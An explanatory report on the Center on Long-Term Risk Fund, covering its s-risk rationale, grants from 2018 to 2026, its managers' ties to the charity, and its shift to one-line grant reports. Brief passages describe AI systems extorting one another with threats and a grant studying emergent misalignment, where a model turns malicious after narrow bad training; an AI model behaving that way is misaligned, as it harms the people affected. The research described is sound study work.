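# The Center on Long-Term Risk Fund: its grants, its published reasons and what came of them

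## 2018 to mid-2019: why the fund was created and what it offered to support

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) Fund is a small fund that makes grants to researchers, students and charities for work that might prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, above all suffering that advanced AI could cause. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity, launched it in November 2018 as the EAF Fund, and it has had its present name since 2020. CLR's *CLR Fund* page lists 46 grants totaling about $1.6 million, the earliest from September 2018 and the latest from March 2026.

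### EAF, CLR and the idea of an s-risk

EAF was part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. It focused on reducing suffering. The Effective Altruism Foundation (2018) budgeted $925,000 and the equivalent of 12 full-time staff for 2019, under two co-executive directors, Jonas Vollmer and Stefan Torges. Its research arm was the Foundational Research Institute, which later became CLR. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page dates the group to July 2013, when volunteers did all the work. The group remained a project of EAF until the end of 2021, when an independent UK charity took over its operations.

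EAF already raised several million dollars a year for other charities, but it conceded in the same plans that its way of doing so poorly suited individual scholars, research groups and little-known organisations, the recipients it had come to think most valuable. A fund could pay them directly, though EAF did not know how many there were. In its *Donation Recommendations 2018* (2018), EAF told donors that a gift to EAF itself was more valuable than a gift to the new fund. Gifts to the fund were less flexible because EAF had promised never to spend them on its own work. EAF also thought the field needed research into what to do more than it needed money for particular interventions.

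The field studies s-risks, short for suffering risks. When the fund launched, the term meant events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts them by cause: incidental s-risks are side effects of some large-scale goal, agential ones come from deliberate harm, and natural ones arise without any agent's intervention. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor made the main early case for reducing s-risks in the Center's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They argue that a civilisation spread through space could contain far more minds than have ever lived, and that a powerful AI with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds for even a slight benefit to its goals. EAF thought very good futures were only about 100 times more likely than very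 bad ones, but gave no calculation for that figure.

Deliberate harm was the part EAF's researchers thought they could do something about. Althaus and Gloor point out that an uncompassionate side in a conflict can extort a compassionate one by threatening to create suffering. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda for CLR, gives the fullest version of the argument. Standard game theory predicts that rational agents won't carry out threats in a one-off encounter. Carrying out a threat hurts both sides, and once the victim has refused, the threatener gains nothing by it. The victim knows this, so the threat is empty.

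Clifton gives several reasons why that comfort may fail. An agent that expects further encounters may carry out threats to build a reputation. Systems with humans in the loop may share the human readiness to punish others even at a loss to oneself, as in experiments where people turn down money because the split is unfair. A threatener may also commit itself in advance to carrying out its threat. AI systems could be unusually good at making such commitments, since they may be able to rewrite their own goals, build successors and inspect one another's workings. The same abilities would help them keep peace agreements, but could also lead two systems to lock in incompatible demands, like two drivers in a game of Chicken who each throw out the steering wheel. The more capable the systems are, the more damage the resulting conflict would do. These concerns apply only if there are several powerful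 actors, and Clifton grants that a single dominant one would, at first sight, make conflict less likely.

### The November 2018 launch

EAF sorted the fund's priorities into two tiers. The first included decision theory, because how AI systems make choices may determine whether they cooperate or fight; AI alignment and fail-safe design, so that systems that fail do comparatively little harm; macrostrategy, or research that might overturn the fund's priorities; and AI governance, to establish cooperative and cautious norms among researchers. The second included the theory and history of conflict, and "moral circle expansion", or efforts to extend moral consideration to all sentient beings. One reader commented that the first tier would suit almost any funder worried about AI. Vollmer agreed, and said the fund was most interested in people working on questions specific to s-risks within those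 areas.

The first fund managers were Gloor, who was responsible for prioritisation at EAF; Brian Tomasik, a prolific writer on suffering-focused ethics who had helped found the Foundational Research Institute; and Vollmer, who also advised the Long-Term Future Fund, another effective altruist fund. All three had ties to EAF, and a simple majority of them could approve a grant. EAF explained that no senior academics could yet judge a proposal by its likely effect on s-risks, so the managers would consult specialists only where that seemed useful.

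The fund held $68,638 on 27 November 2018, and EAF expected to allocate between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the first year. It hoped to raise the money from individual effective altruists, from professional poker players through a matching challenge, and perhaps from other large donors. Besides ordinary grants, it planned to try requests for proposals, prizes, scholarships and teaching buy-outs, in which a grant pays a university to release an academic from teaching.

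EAF made looser commitments about reporting. It said it would experiment with ways of publishing the reasoning behind individual grants and of evaluating past ones, for instance by using predictions, though this would probably depend on the number and size of the grants. It expected to make grants at least every six months, but the Center on Long-Term Risk lists no payments between 27 November 2018 and 6 September 2019.

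Two grants already stood on the books at the launch. The first, of 18 September 2018, gave $26,000 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, to survey the effective altruism community's views on population ethics (roughly, how to value the creation of happy or unhappy lives). The managers reasoned that people who know one another's values can cooperate more easily, and that open discussion might lead some to change their priorities in a way they would endorse. They trusted David Moss, who had experience with similar surveys, to do the work well, and thought it unlikely that anyone else would pay for it. Part of the money went to a representative survey of attitudes towards reducing the suffering of wild animals, which the managers considered less valuable. (The launch announcement describes this second survey as a separate, smaller grant; the later list includes it in the $26,000.)

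The other grant, dated 27 November 2018, was a $27,450 teaching buy-out for Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosophy PhD student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. It would double his research time for a year. He studied acausal interaction, which rests on the idea that two agents who reason in the same way will tend to make the same choice. Each can therefore treat its own decision as evidence about the other's, even if they never communicate. In principle, they could trade favours or make threats on that basis. The managers wanted to know whether such interactions between AI systems are possible and what they would imply for effective altruists' priorities. Only a handful of people had done scholarly work on the topic, and Kokotajlo's earlier writing and proposals had impressed the managers.

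### Objections to the mission and the name

EAF's announcement first gave the fund's mission as addressing "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from AI. A reader objected to treating s-risks and worst-case risks as the same thing. In the 2016 essay's own example, an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones counts as an s-risk. The reader thought such a future, with ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, would be a pretty amazing outcome, and asked whether the fund's managers considered human extinction more benign.

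One of them replied that EAF would drop the equation, and it did. In the edited wording, the fund aims for a better long-term future and supports work against only "the worst s-risks" that advanced AI might bring. The manager said he personally held the view on extinction that worried the reader, while Vollmer agreed with the reader. He said this would not affect decisions, because the fund wanted to avoid anything that was weakly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. Another reply from the fund's side allowed exceptions for futures that are uncontroversially terrible or that account for most of the expected harm. The voting rule did not enforce the policy, since two managers could outvote the third. The choice of topics probably gave more protection, because few people of any moral outlook would object to AI systems that settle disputes without fighting.

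Center on Long-Term Risk later changed the definition too. The essay now describes s-risks as risks of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the future suffering that one expects and could influence. This did not resolve the original complaint, because the essay still gives the 10²⁵ unhappy beings as an example of an s-risk. The new definition also drew an objection in the launch thread. If a terrible event is almost certain, expected future suffering already includes it, so its arrival adds almost nothing to the total, and on one reading it is not an s-risk. The critic suggested comparing the world with the event to the world without it, which solves that problem but leaves another. If people come to think a second, worse event is more likely, expected suffering rises, and the first event can stop being an s-risk although nothing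 about it has changed.

Another reader complained that the name "EAF Fund" meant nothing to outsiders and proposed alternatives such as "suffering reduction fund". EAF had considered "S-risk Fund" but rejected it because that name would make it harder to raise money from people new to these ideas, including poker professionals. The reader thought this made matters worse, since donors who did not understand the aim might be giving because they knew the people involved. EAF answered that it always told donors the fund was about reducing suffering in the long-term future, and that other funds also rest on arguments their donors haven't absorbed. It agreed that a new name could make sense. It eventually chose "CLR Fund", which doesn't mention suffering either, following the Effective Altruism Foundation's wider plan to drop its own name.

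### The July 2019 call for applications

The EAF Fund (2019) opened its first public call in July 2019, with a deadline of 12 August and about $800,000 to give away, nearly twelve times its balance at launch. It offered grants for research on a list of topics and for building capacity, such as scholarships, workshops and self-study.

Surrogate goals came first on the list of work the fund offered to support. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann credits the idea to a conversation with Caspar Oesterheld and illustrates it with Alice, who fears that someone will extort money from her by threatening her life. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat,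 the result is a harmless sphere rather than her death.

Clifton gives a numerical example of this. A Threatener demands something from a Target, and an AI agent makes the Target's decisions. Each cell lists the Target's true payoff first and the Threatener's second.

| | Threaten the true goal | Threaten the surrogate goal | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
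| Agent refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

Without the middle column, the bad cell is the one at the lower left, where the Target loses 10 and the Threatener loses 2. They can end up there if each expects the other to back down. The surrogate goal adds the middle column. The agent treats a carried-out surrogate threat as a loss of 10, the same as a real one, so it gives in exactly as often as before, but the Target loses nothing when a surrogate threat is carried out. The Threatener prefers the surrogate threat because it loses slightly less by carrying it out. If the agent refuses one threat in five, the Target's average loss from being threatened falls from 6 to 4, while the Threatener's average gain rises only from 3.60 to 3.62.

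The scheme works only if the Threatener believes the surrogate goal is real and the agent remains as willing to give in as before. Giving in more often would invite extortion, while giving in less often might provoke punishment aimed at the true goal. Clifton also worries that an agent might protect its surrogate goal with a second surrogate, and that one with a third, each slightly more attractive to threaten than the last, until the Target has given away far more than it would have with a single surrogate.

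Researchers later recast surrogate goals as a special case of the safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and leave the decision to delegates. If both send armies to demand it, they go to war and each country loses 3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If both hold back, each gets 1. The countries then agree to instruct their delegates to send no armies, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if each country would lose 3. The delegates face a game with the same structure as before, so they should play it the same way, but where there would have been a war, there is now an unarmed clash that is actually worth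 1 to each country.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the game of Chicken to explain why two parties might not simply agree on a fair split. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither sees a coin toss as a gain. Both can accept a safe Pareto improvement, because neither has to give up their own forecast. The weak point is the assumption that delegates will play the new game exactly as they would have played the old one, since they may know that the worst outcome is now less harmful.

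Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, faced this problem when they tried to make language models react to a threat to burn $100 as they would to a threat to spend $100 on hostile advertising. In one of their methods, the model detects the surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and answers the translation in a fresh context without the original. Across 101 scenarios, this method and additional training of the model both worked much better than a plain instruction, and the translation method had the fewest side effects. The experiments tested how the agent responds, but not whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal.

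The second topic in the call was program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation might give each player 3, mutual defection 2 each, and a lone defector 4 while the cooperator gets 1. In the ordinary game both defect, since each gets more by defecting whatever the other does. If both instead submit a program that cooperates when the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects, the codes match and each player gets 3. A player who switches to different code meets defection and gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch. This cooperation is fragile, because two such programs that differ by a single character will defect on each other. A robot's code may also return "cooperate" while its hand presses the button for defection, a problem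 EAF called a "credibility gap".

EAF also wanted research on how people will behave in high-stakes dealings with advanced AI, a subject that behavioural game theory had hardly touched. It asked which technologies will make threats, or refusals to give in to them, more credible, and cited research on cryptography and ransomware as models for this work. On acausal interaction, it wanted formal accounts of bargaining and estimates of the physical and computational limits on the simulations that some forms of it would need. It also sought better theories of rational choice for agents that have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about.

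For AI policy and strategy, by contrast, EAF was very interested in applications but in most cases recommended against a specific focus on s-risks, because the field was still too young. It could not say what particular work it would fund, and it warned that the round would be most worthwhile for people who already knew its research and priorities.

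## Late 2019 to 2021: the grants with published reasons

The first open round led to six grants worth $221,306, a little over a quarter of the money on offer.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Arif Ahmed | A year free of teaching for research on decision theory | $81,503 |
| Tobias Pulver | A master's degree, as a move into AI governance | $63,456 |
| Wild Animal Initiative | A long-term approach to wild-animal welfare | $39,200 |
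| Modeling Cooperation, a team of four | Models of cooperation in technology races | $20,000 |
| Jaime Sevilla | A model of when actions are urgent | $12,147 |
| Riley Harris | Travel to summer schools and conferences | $5,000 |

None of the six paid for research on surrogate goals or program games, the topics at the head of the call.

In mid-December 2019 the fund still held about $600,000, partly, EAF said, because it had failed to find a research analyst for grantmaking. In *Launching the EAF Fund*, it had expected an analyst to support the managers and perhaps take on some of their responsibilities. During 2019 it offered two people jobs, one as the analyst and one in operations, but one declined and the other's appointment failed within months. EAF later thought it should have hired more slowly and understood the roles better first. It again advised donors to give to EAF rather than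 to the fund, this time because the fund could not absorb much more money.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gives reasons for all 18 grants that it dates from September 2019 to December 2021, and often includes the fund managers' doubts. Including later renewals, these grants total about $1.1 million, roughly two-thirds of the money on the fund's grant list. *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, covers the fund's grants as part of a general review and refers readers elsewhere for the details.

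### How the managers judged the first applicants

Ahmed, a reader in philosophy at the University of Cambridge, planned to write a book on evidential decision theory, the view that people should choose the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Under its main rival, causal decision theory, only the act's effects matter. The standard case that separates them is Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. A causal theorist takes both, because the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. An evidential theorist takes only the closed box, because if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who do this get $990,000 on average, while people who take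 both get $11,000.

The acausal interactions that Kokotajlo studied depend on the same question. The managers hoped that a better theory of such cases could eventually help competing AI systems cooperate. They also wanted more academic philosophers to see where causal reasoning falls short, so they had already taken a side in the dispute. They doubted that the work would ever apply to AI safety, but Ahmed had an excellent record in a field where much of the work came from outside universities. The grant would also give the fund some practice in paying academics.

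The managers were much less impressed by Modeling Cooperation's proposal. Miles Tidmarsh, Vasily Kuznetsov, Paolo Bova and Jonas Emanuel Müller asked for $75,000 to extend "Racing to the Precipice", a model in which teams racing to build a powerful technology can cut back on safety to finish first. They wanted to use agent-based modelling, which simulates interactions among many individual decision-makers. Many of the fund's advisers liked the general direction, but the one who examined the project most closely was tentatively negative and thought the team needed more research experience. Another doubted that agent-based modelling could yet produce useful insights about AI races. The managers added that the team kept asking for outside comments but made less productive use of criticism than other grantees did.

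The managers gave the team $20,000 anyway and encouraged it to consider other lines of research. They saw the money mainly as an investment in the four people's careers, and admired Müller's long commitment to effective altruism and his awareness that such work could accidentally do harm. Some of the managers also thought their own pessimism might be mistaken. A smaller grant was a reasonable hedge, but it makes the result hard to judge, because if the team continued the original project and it failed, the managers could still say they had paid for what the team learned.

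They made a similar bet on Sevilla, who wanted to work out when an action is time-sensitive. He also hoped to refine the "option value" argument for preventing extinction, which holds that if humanity survives, it can decide later what sort of future it wants. The managers thought such insights were very hard to produce, and that applying standard models to his scenarios was not a priority for reducing s-risks. They might have turned him down if they had not seen his draft paper on quantum computing and AI alignment. In *My experience as a CLR grantee and visiting researcher at CSER*, Sevilla recalls no major bureaucracy and says he sent monthly updates by choice.

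Harris, a master's student in Adelaide, was interested in game theory and behavioural economics. The fund paid for him to attend summer schools and conferences abroad and to find out whether an economics PhD would suit him. One manager was unsure whether he could learn about s-risk research quickly, do outstanding original work or explain his thinking clearly.

The grant to the Wild Animal Initiative had the weakest connection to the fund's purpose. Its managers said outright that research on wild-animal welfare did not contribute to their main priorities, although it might increase people's concern for preventing suffering. They had not evaluated the organisation thoroughly, and found its ideas about the long-term future underdeveloped and some of its hopes for the project too optimistic. They did want to know whether interventions in nature are feasible, whether they can be reversed and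 how long they last. They also admitted that they had approved the grant partly because the fund had so much money. (A project that EAF once housed had become part of the Initiative, which the managers disclosed.)

They said they might make no more grants in this area, but in August 2020 they gave $47,409 to Animal Ethics, a charity that wanted to bring wild-animal suffering into academic research and mainstream animal advocacy. Again they did not investigate very thoroughly. They trusted the charity's leaders, and thought it valuable for people to recognise a problem even when it is inconvenient and hard to solve. They worried that careless activists could do harm, for instance by campaigning to destroy rainforests because wild animals suffer there, but Animal Ethics seemed aware of this danger. Before considering another grant, they planned to check whether such work was "robustly valuable"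 by their own standards.

### Grants to former staff

Tobias Pulver had worked for CLR before deciding that AI governance suited him better. His grant, mostly for living costs, supported a two-year master's degree at ETH Zurich, and the fund added $1,941 in 2021 for survey work. In June 2020 the managers also approved a grant for Johannes Treutlein, another former CLR staff member, to do a master's degree at the University of Toronto. He planned to study multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. The pandemic delayed his start and he later extended his studies, so his total reached $144,579, more than the fund gave any other individual in this period.

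The managers had evidence of both grantees' ability. Pulver had good grades, a place on a competitive course and an independent research project that the managers considered sound. Treutlein had offers from several competitive master's and PhD programmes, and had co-written a paper on decision theory with established philosophers. He did not intend to make s-risks the main focus of his career, though his plans drew on CLR's research agenda.

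The Center on Long-Term Risk defends the two grants in almost identical words. It says that two of the three managers had worked with the applicant and were highly confident in their assessment of him, and that the third was also in favour. They had considered the conflict of interest carefully and felt confident enough to go ahead "in this particular case". They added that grants within their existing network were especially cost-effective, but that they were also spending time getting to know other candidates.

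A former colleague knows things about an applicant that a CV leaves out, and a small fund without an analyst can't easily learn such things about strangers. But that closeness also makes it harder to hold everyone to one standard. The managers took the Modeling Cooperation proposal to outside advisers and reported the criticism. They mention no outside review for Pulver or Treutlein, whose grants were several times larger. They also don't say that either manager with a working relationship took no part in the decision. If both had stepped aside, only one manager would have been left, and all three managers had ties to EAF.

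Kaj Sotala, also a former staff member, received €45,000 ($50,083) in January 2020 to continue his research on the mind as a collection of interacting agents and what this implies for cooperation and the nature of suffering. He had co-written an influential early paper on whether superintelligent AI would cause or prevent astronomical suffering. Readers of LessWrong, an online forum, had received his recent work well, and the managers particularly liked his plan to turn it into academic papers. They considered much of his research only indirectly relevant to s-risks. They explained that a grant suited him better than a job at CLR because his research lay outside its priorities. That is a good reason for CLR not to employ him, but it doesn't explain as well why a fund with similar priorities should pay for his research.

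In August 2021 the fund awarded Caspar Oesterheld $50,000 towards his PhD in computer science, and later doubled the grant. The managers wanted to give him more time for research and let him visit collaborators, especially as he was likely to move to a new lab at Carnegie Mellon University that focused on his interests. They cited his solid publication record and his commitment to CLR's mission. They did not mention that he had worked at the Foundational Research Institute, CLR's predecessor, which CLR noted in a footnote to its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. Including Oesterheld, former staff received about $360,000, nearly a third of the money in the 18 grants.

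### From application rounds to individual support

*First application round of the EAF Fund* said that EAF expected to hold another round before the end of 2019, and EAF then planned at least one for 2020. By the end of 2020, CLR had found general application rounds "not to be very valuable so far", though it did not explain further. It intended instead to investigate particular fields and approach promising people itself. The fund began accepting applications at any time.

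CLR looked briefly into three fields in 2020: moral circle expansion, risks from malevolent people, and bargaining between AI systems that learn. Only the last led it to pursue specific grants. Even there, it wanted to publish its own research first so that potential grantees could see the kind of work it valued. Meanwhile, some of its staff had begun to advise CERR, a new and much larger funder.

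The fund mostly supported individuals. Anthony DiGiovanni, a PhD student in statistics at the University of Michigan, received $83,343 over three semesters so that he would not have to teach an introductory class. CLR had already accepted him for its summer fellowship, and his supervisor agreed that teaching would be worse for his career. He estimated that the first $36,081 would free 15 hours a week for 15 weeks. That works out at about $160 an hour, because the grant had to cover his tuition as well as his living costs. Rory Svarc, a master's student in economics in London, received $28,528, which he expected would save him from taking a full-time job of about 45 hours a week. The managers thought the grant might well save him less time than that but still judged it worthwhile. They knew him from two earlier applications and liked how he combined ideas from different disciplines.

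In May 2021 the fund granted Nisan Stiennon $81,000 for a year of theoretical work. He would otherwise have spent the year in industry. CLR wanted AI agents that reliably cooperate with any other agent that is trying to cooperate. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself does not do this. A better rule requires a definition of "trying to cooperate", and Stiennon proposed to look for one by proving theorems about agents that can read each other's source code. The managers relied on his CV, a reference and one conversation with a CLR staff member. They were unsure about his exact methods but thought the chance of progress was high enough to justify the grant.

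Several groups, including CLR, had published plans for making systems of many AIs safe, but it remained unclear which disasters the work was meant to prevent or what success would look like. Samuel Martin, who had a background in multi-agent reinforcement learning, set out to connect the plans to specific catastrophe scenarios. The fund gave him £12,000 for three months, then renewed the grant twice, each time with £24,000 for six months. This let the managers see some results before they committed most of the money, which they couldn't do with a two-year scholarship paid in advance.

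Three small grants in 2021 supported careers rather than projects. Timothy Chan received £4,500 to spend four months in Beijing alongside others working on global priorities. An anonymous recipient got $7,200 to take time to think about what to do next, and Winston Oswald-Drummond got $7,000 for a consultant to help him transfer to a better university. For the last two, the managers cited a strong commitment to CLR's mission and the chance of important contributions later, but no past work. Such grants cost little, but commitment alone doesn't show whether someone will go on to contribute.

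All three original managers left the fund around this time. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, Emery Cooper replaced Gloor, Torges replaced Vollmer, Tobias Baumann replaced Tomasik, and Chi Nguyen joined as a fourth manager. The handover was gradual. Vollmer left CLR in June 2020 but helped decide on Stiennon's grant the following year, with Tomasik as the only other manager listed. Tomasik's name still appears on the grant to Oswald-Drummond of 23 December 2021. The change did not make the fund more independent of CLR, since Cooper and Torges worked for CLR and Baumann and Nguyen sat on its board.

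The fund still had plenty of money. It held $576,879 on 30 November 2020, slightly less than it had held a year earlier, although its list shows payments of about $285,000 in between. New donations must have replaced most of that, perhaps along with stock market gains, since CLR invested money it did not expect to need soon.

### The University of Michigan grant

The largest grant on the fund's list, $251,060, went to the University of Michigan in October 2021. It was larger than the whole first round and supported two years of work under Michael Wellman, a professor of computer science. The money paid for some of Wellman's time, a graduate student, part of a senior research scientist's time, travel and computing. Wellman wanted to improve a method called empirical game-theoretic analysis and use it to design and test AI agents that bargain.

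Ordinary game theory starts from a table of each player's payoff for every combination of strategies. Nobody can write that table for a long negotiation between two AI systems, because there are too many possible strategies and no formula for how they fare against each other. Empirical game-theoretic analysis uses simulations to build a small version of the table.

Suppose two agents have to divide $10. The researchers begin with two strategies: a "firm" agent demands $7 and never gives way, while a "flexible" one starts high and makes concessions. They run each pairing many times and average the results, which might look like this, with the row agent's payoff first:

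| | Firm | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Flexible | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

Next they find this small game's three equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which neither agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. In two of them, one agent is firm and the other flexible. In the third, each agent is firm at random 40% of the time and earns $4.20 on average whichever strategy it uses. Both are then firm in 16% of encounters, and those end without a deal.

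The researchers then check whether a strategy outside the table would do better, typically by using reinforcement learning to train a new agent against the equilibrium. Suppose the new agent learns to hold out for a while and then give in. It averages $2.80 against a firm opponent, because it loses a little through delay, and $6 against a flexible one. Against the mixture it earns 0.4 × 2.80 + 0.6 × 6, or $4.72, which is more than $4.20, so the old equilibrium fails. The researchers add the new strategy to the table, simulate the missing pairings and solve the larger game, then repeat the cycle until they find no further improvement.

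Averages from too few simulation runs can point to the wrong equilibrium, and a failed search for a better strategy doesn't prove that none exists. Each new strategy also has to play against all the others, so filling the table takes more and more computation. Where there are several equilibria, the method doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. This matters for the conflicts CLR worries about, because two developers could each train an agent that does well in one of the equilibria above, and both agents could turn out to be firm when they meet. CLR had spent much of 2020 on this problem, and on the idea that AI developers might reduce it by coordinating some features of their systems.

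CLR thought the grant could help in two ways. Papers from the project might draw the attention of researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning to bargaining problems. Other researchers might also make technical progress using the tools that Wellman's group produced, such as training environments and ready-made algorithms for learning to bargain. But a tool that trains agents to bargain better won't necessarily make them more peaceful, since an agent can also earn more by holding out for better terms.

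The managers had good reasons to trust Wellman. He was an accomplished researcher in the right fields, was affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and had spoken at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another AI safety group. They disagreed about "the ultimate merit of this line of research" but concluded that it was a bet worth taking. The Center on Long-Term Risk does not say who had doubts or what they were. Although this was the fund's largest grant, the published account of it is less informative than the one for the $20,000 grant to Modeling Cooperation, which includes each critic's objections.

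After this payment, the fund still had CHF 597,000 (about $650,000) in early December 2021, including donations that partner organisations had yet to pass on. The Center on Long-Term Risk planned to use the fund in 2022 "mostly to support individuals in our community".

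## 2022 to 2026: smaller grants and one-line reports

In 2021 some of CLR's staff advised CERR, which gave them a say over far larger sums than the fund could offer. CLR's review of that year lists three things CERR did partly on their recommendation. It invested in Anthropic, then a newly announced AI company. It committed $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation, which pays for research on AI that cooperates well with people and with other AI systems. It also gave $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The new foundation's first major grant, of $500,000, went to the same lab, according to its *Announcements*.

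None of this money came from the CLR Fund, which CLR kept separate from CERR. The two cooperative AI commitments alone come to about eleven times everything the fund has paid out since 2018. According to the EA Forum's wiki, CERR's assets grew from about $45 million in late 2020 to about $550 million in September 2021, mostly in holdings that were hard to sell, then fell to about $200 million by July 2022.

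CLR called itself "ambivalent" about its advice. It was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations, but it had failed to make progress on studying whole problem areas systematically and, like the fund, had mostly looked into opportunities it heard about through people it already knew. CERR, which CLR was advising, was also one of CLR's main donors. *CLR's Annual Report 2021* notes that CERR gave it about $1.24 million.

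CERR changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. Jonas Vollmer, one of the CLR Fund's first managers, co-founded it. In 2025 the CLR Fund made $1,300 in grants. Macroscopic gave around $30 million that year, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* entry.

### What the fund paid for

From June 2022 to March 2026 the fund made 26 grants worth about $470,000, converting pounds at $1.25. The table compares them with the 20 earlier entries on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list. Amounts are rounded, and the first column includes some later renewals of grants that began before 2022.

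| Purpose | 2018 to 2021 | 2022 to 2026 | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 9 grants, $605,000 | 16 grants, $172,000 | 25 grants, $777,000 |
| Study | 5 grants, $422,000 | 7 grants, $269,000 | 12 grants, $691,000 |
| Teaching buy-outs | 2 grants, $109,000 | 2 grants, $25,000 | 4 grants, $134,000 |
| Career support | 4 grants, $26,000 | 1 grant, $5,000 | 5 grants, $30,000 |
| Total | 20 grants, $1.16 million | 26 grants, $0.47 million | 46 grants, $1.63 million |

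Grants for study account for roughly two-fifths of the money on the whole list and well over half since 2022. Research has received more overall only because of the University of Michigan grant. All 26 grants after that one went to individuals. The median grant fell from about $43,000 to about $11,000, though a small part of the drop comes from CLR listing some repeat grants separately where it used to combine them.

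Degrees are expensive to fund because the grants often cover living costs as well as fees. The largest of the later grants, $85,144, went to Timothy Chan in July 2022 for a master's in computer science for graduates of other subjects. Sylvester Kollin received £39,180 for a master's in the philosophy of science at the London School of Economics, and Eleos Citrini received $38,511 for one at Cambridge on the ethics of AI and data. Ali Ladak received £18,000 for the final year of a PhD on how people judge the moral standing of animals and of AI systems that might have experiences. Two anonymous students received $60,911 between them.

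Half of the research money went to two people. Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea got £43,000 for a year's work on the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon, and Samuel Martin got £26,000 to continue linking research on systems of many AIs to s-risk scenarios. The other 14 research grants averaged about $6,000, enough for a few weeks or months of work.

Several of the smaller grants stayed close to the topics of the 2019 call. Nathaniel Sauerberg received $15,277 in 2023 to free him from teaching while he studied safe Pareto improvements that depend on cryptographic commitments. These commitments let someone fix a choice in advance without revealing it and later prove that they haven't changed it. Sung En Chiang received £2,000 the next year for research on the "cheating problem" in such schemes, presumably the risk that one side announces a change to how it bargains and then doesn't keep to it.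 Chan received another £9,000 in 2024 for a joint project testing AI models for punitive behaviour. Clifton's research agenda had listed a readiness to punish as one reason threats might be carried out.

Two grants concerned infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should act when no hypothesis it can hold fully describes the world. The agent considers a set of probability distributions and picks the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. Lukas Holter Melgaard received £9,600 to spend three months summarising the work of Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the theory. Paul Rapoport received $9,000 for research that he wrote up as "Infra-bayesian Agents Play Population Games for Fabulous Prizes".

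The fund made very few grants after December 2024. Anders Cairns Woodruff got $1,300 in October 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to act maliciously in unrelated situations. Matt Hampton got $5,000 in February 2026 to model the conditions required for particular harmful scenarios, and Tim Parker got £1,200 in March for work on acausal interactions between AI systems. CLR had listed no further grants as of 25 November 2026.

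### From written reasons to single lines

CLR gives written reasons for every entry up to December 2021 and for none after that. It published a full paragraph of reasons for funding Timothy Chan's £4,500 stay in Beijing. His grant for a master's a year later was 13 times as large, but CLR describes it only as a "scholarship for completing a computer science conversion Masters". It says Hein de Haan's €2,500 grant was for independent research on "Timeless Sentientism" but doesn't explain the phrase.

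The missing reasons would have been most informative where the managers already had something to judge. By January 2023 they had paid Martin for 15 months of work, and they must have formed a view of it before giving him another £26,000. Donors can't tell whether the managers were impressed by his results or wanted to give him more time to produce some. The previous managers had also promised to investigate the value of work on wild-animal suffering before funding Animal Ethics again. In November 2022 their successors paid £8,000 for Gary O'Brien to research the long-term suffering of wild animals. The promise may not have applied to his project, which was academic research rather than advocacy, but CLR has never said publicly whether the investigation took place or published any findings from it.

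There are reasonable arguments for shorter reports. The earlier ones included doubts about named people at the start of their careers, and those remarks are still online. Reports also take time to write, and few donors would want a manager to spend an afternoon justifying a £1,200 grant.

But CLR has not used either argument to explain the change. Its fund page says only that anonymous recipients asked CLR not to publish their details, and that the charity paying them knows who they are. This doesn't explain why reasons are missing as well as names, since CLR briefly explained an anonymous grant in 2021. In its review of 2022, CLR said that limited staff capacity had held back its work with the s-risk community, which included running the fund. It also reported a sudden funding shortfall that led it to cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, with some staff taking voluntary pay cuts. The shortfall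 can't have started the change, because the single-line entries began in June 2022 and CLR was still attributing the shortfall to "recent events" when it set its plans for 2023.

CLR leaves much of its research unpublished because it thinks that drawing attention to s-risks could do harm. That concern might also justify saying little about Hampton's harmful scenarios, but it hardly applies to a degree in the philosophy of science.

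As a compromise, the fund could have written a paragraph on each grant of more than $20,000. Only eight of the 26 grants were that large, so this would have taken little work over two and a half years, and those eight account for nearly three-quarters of the money.

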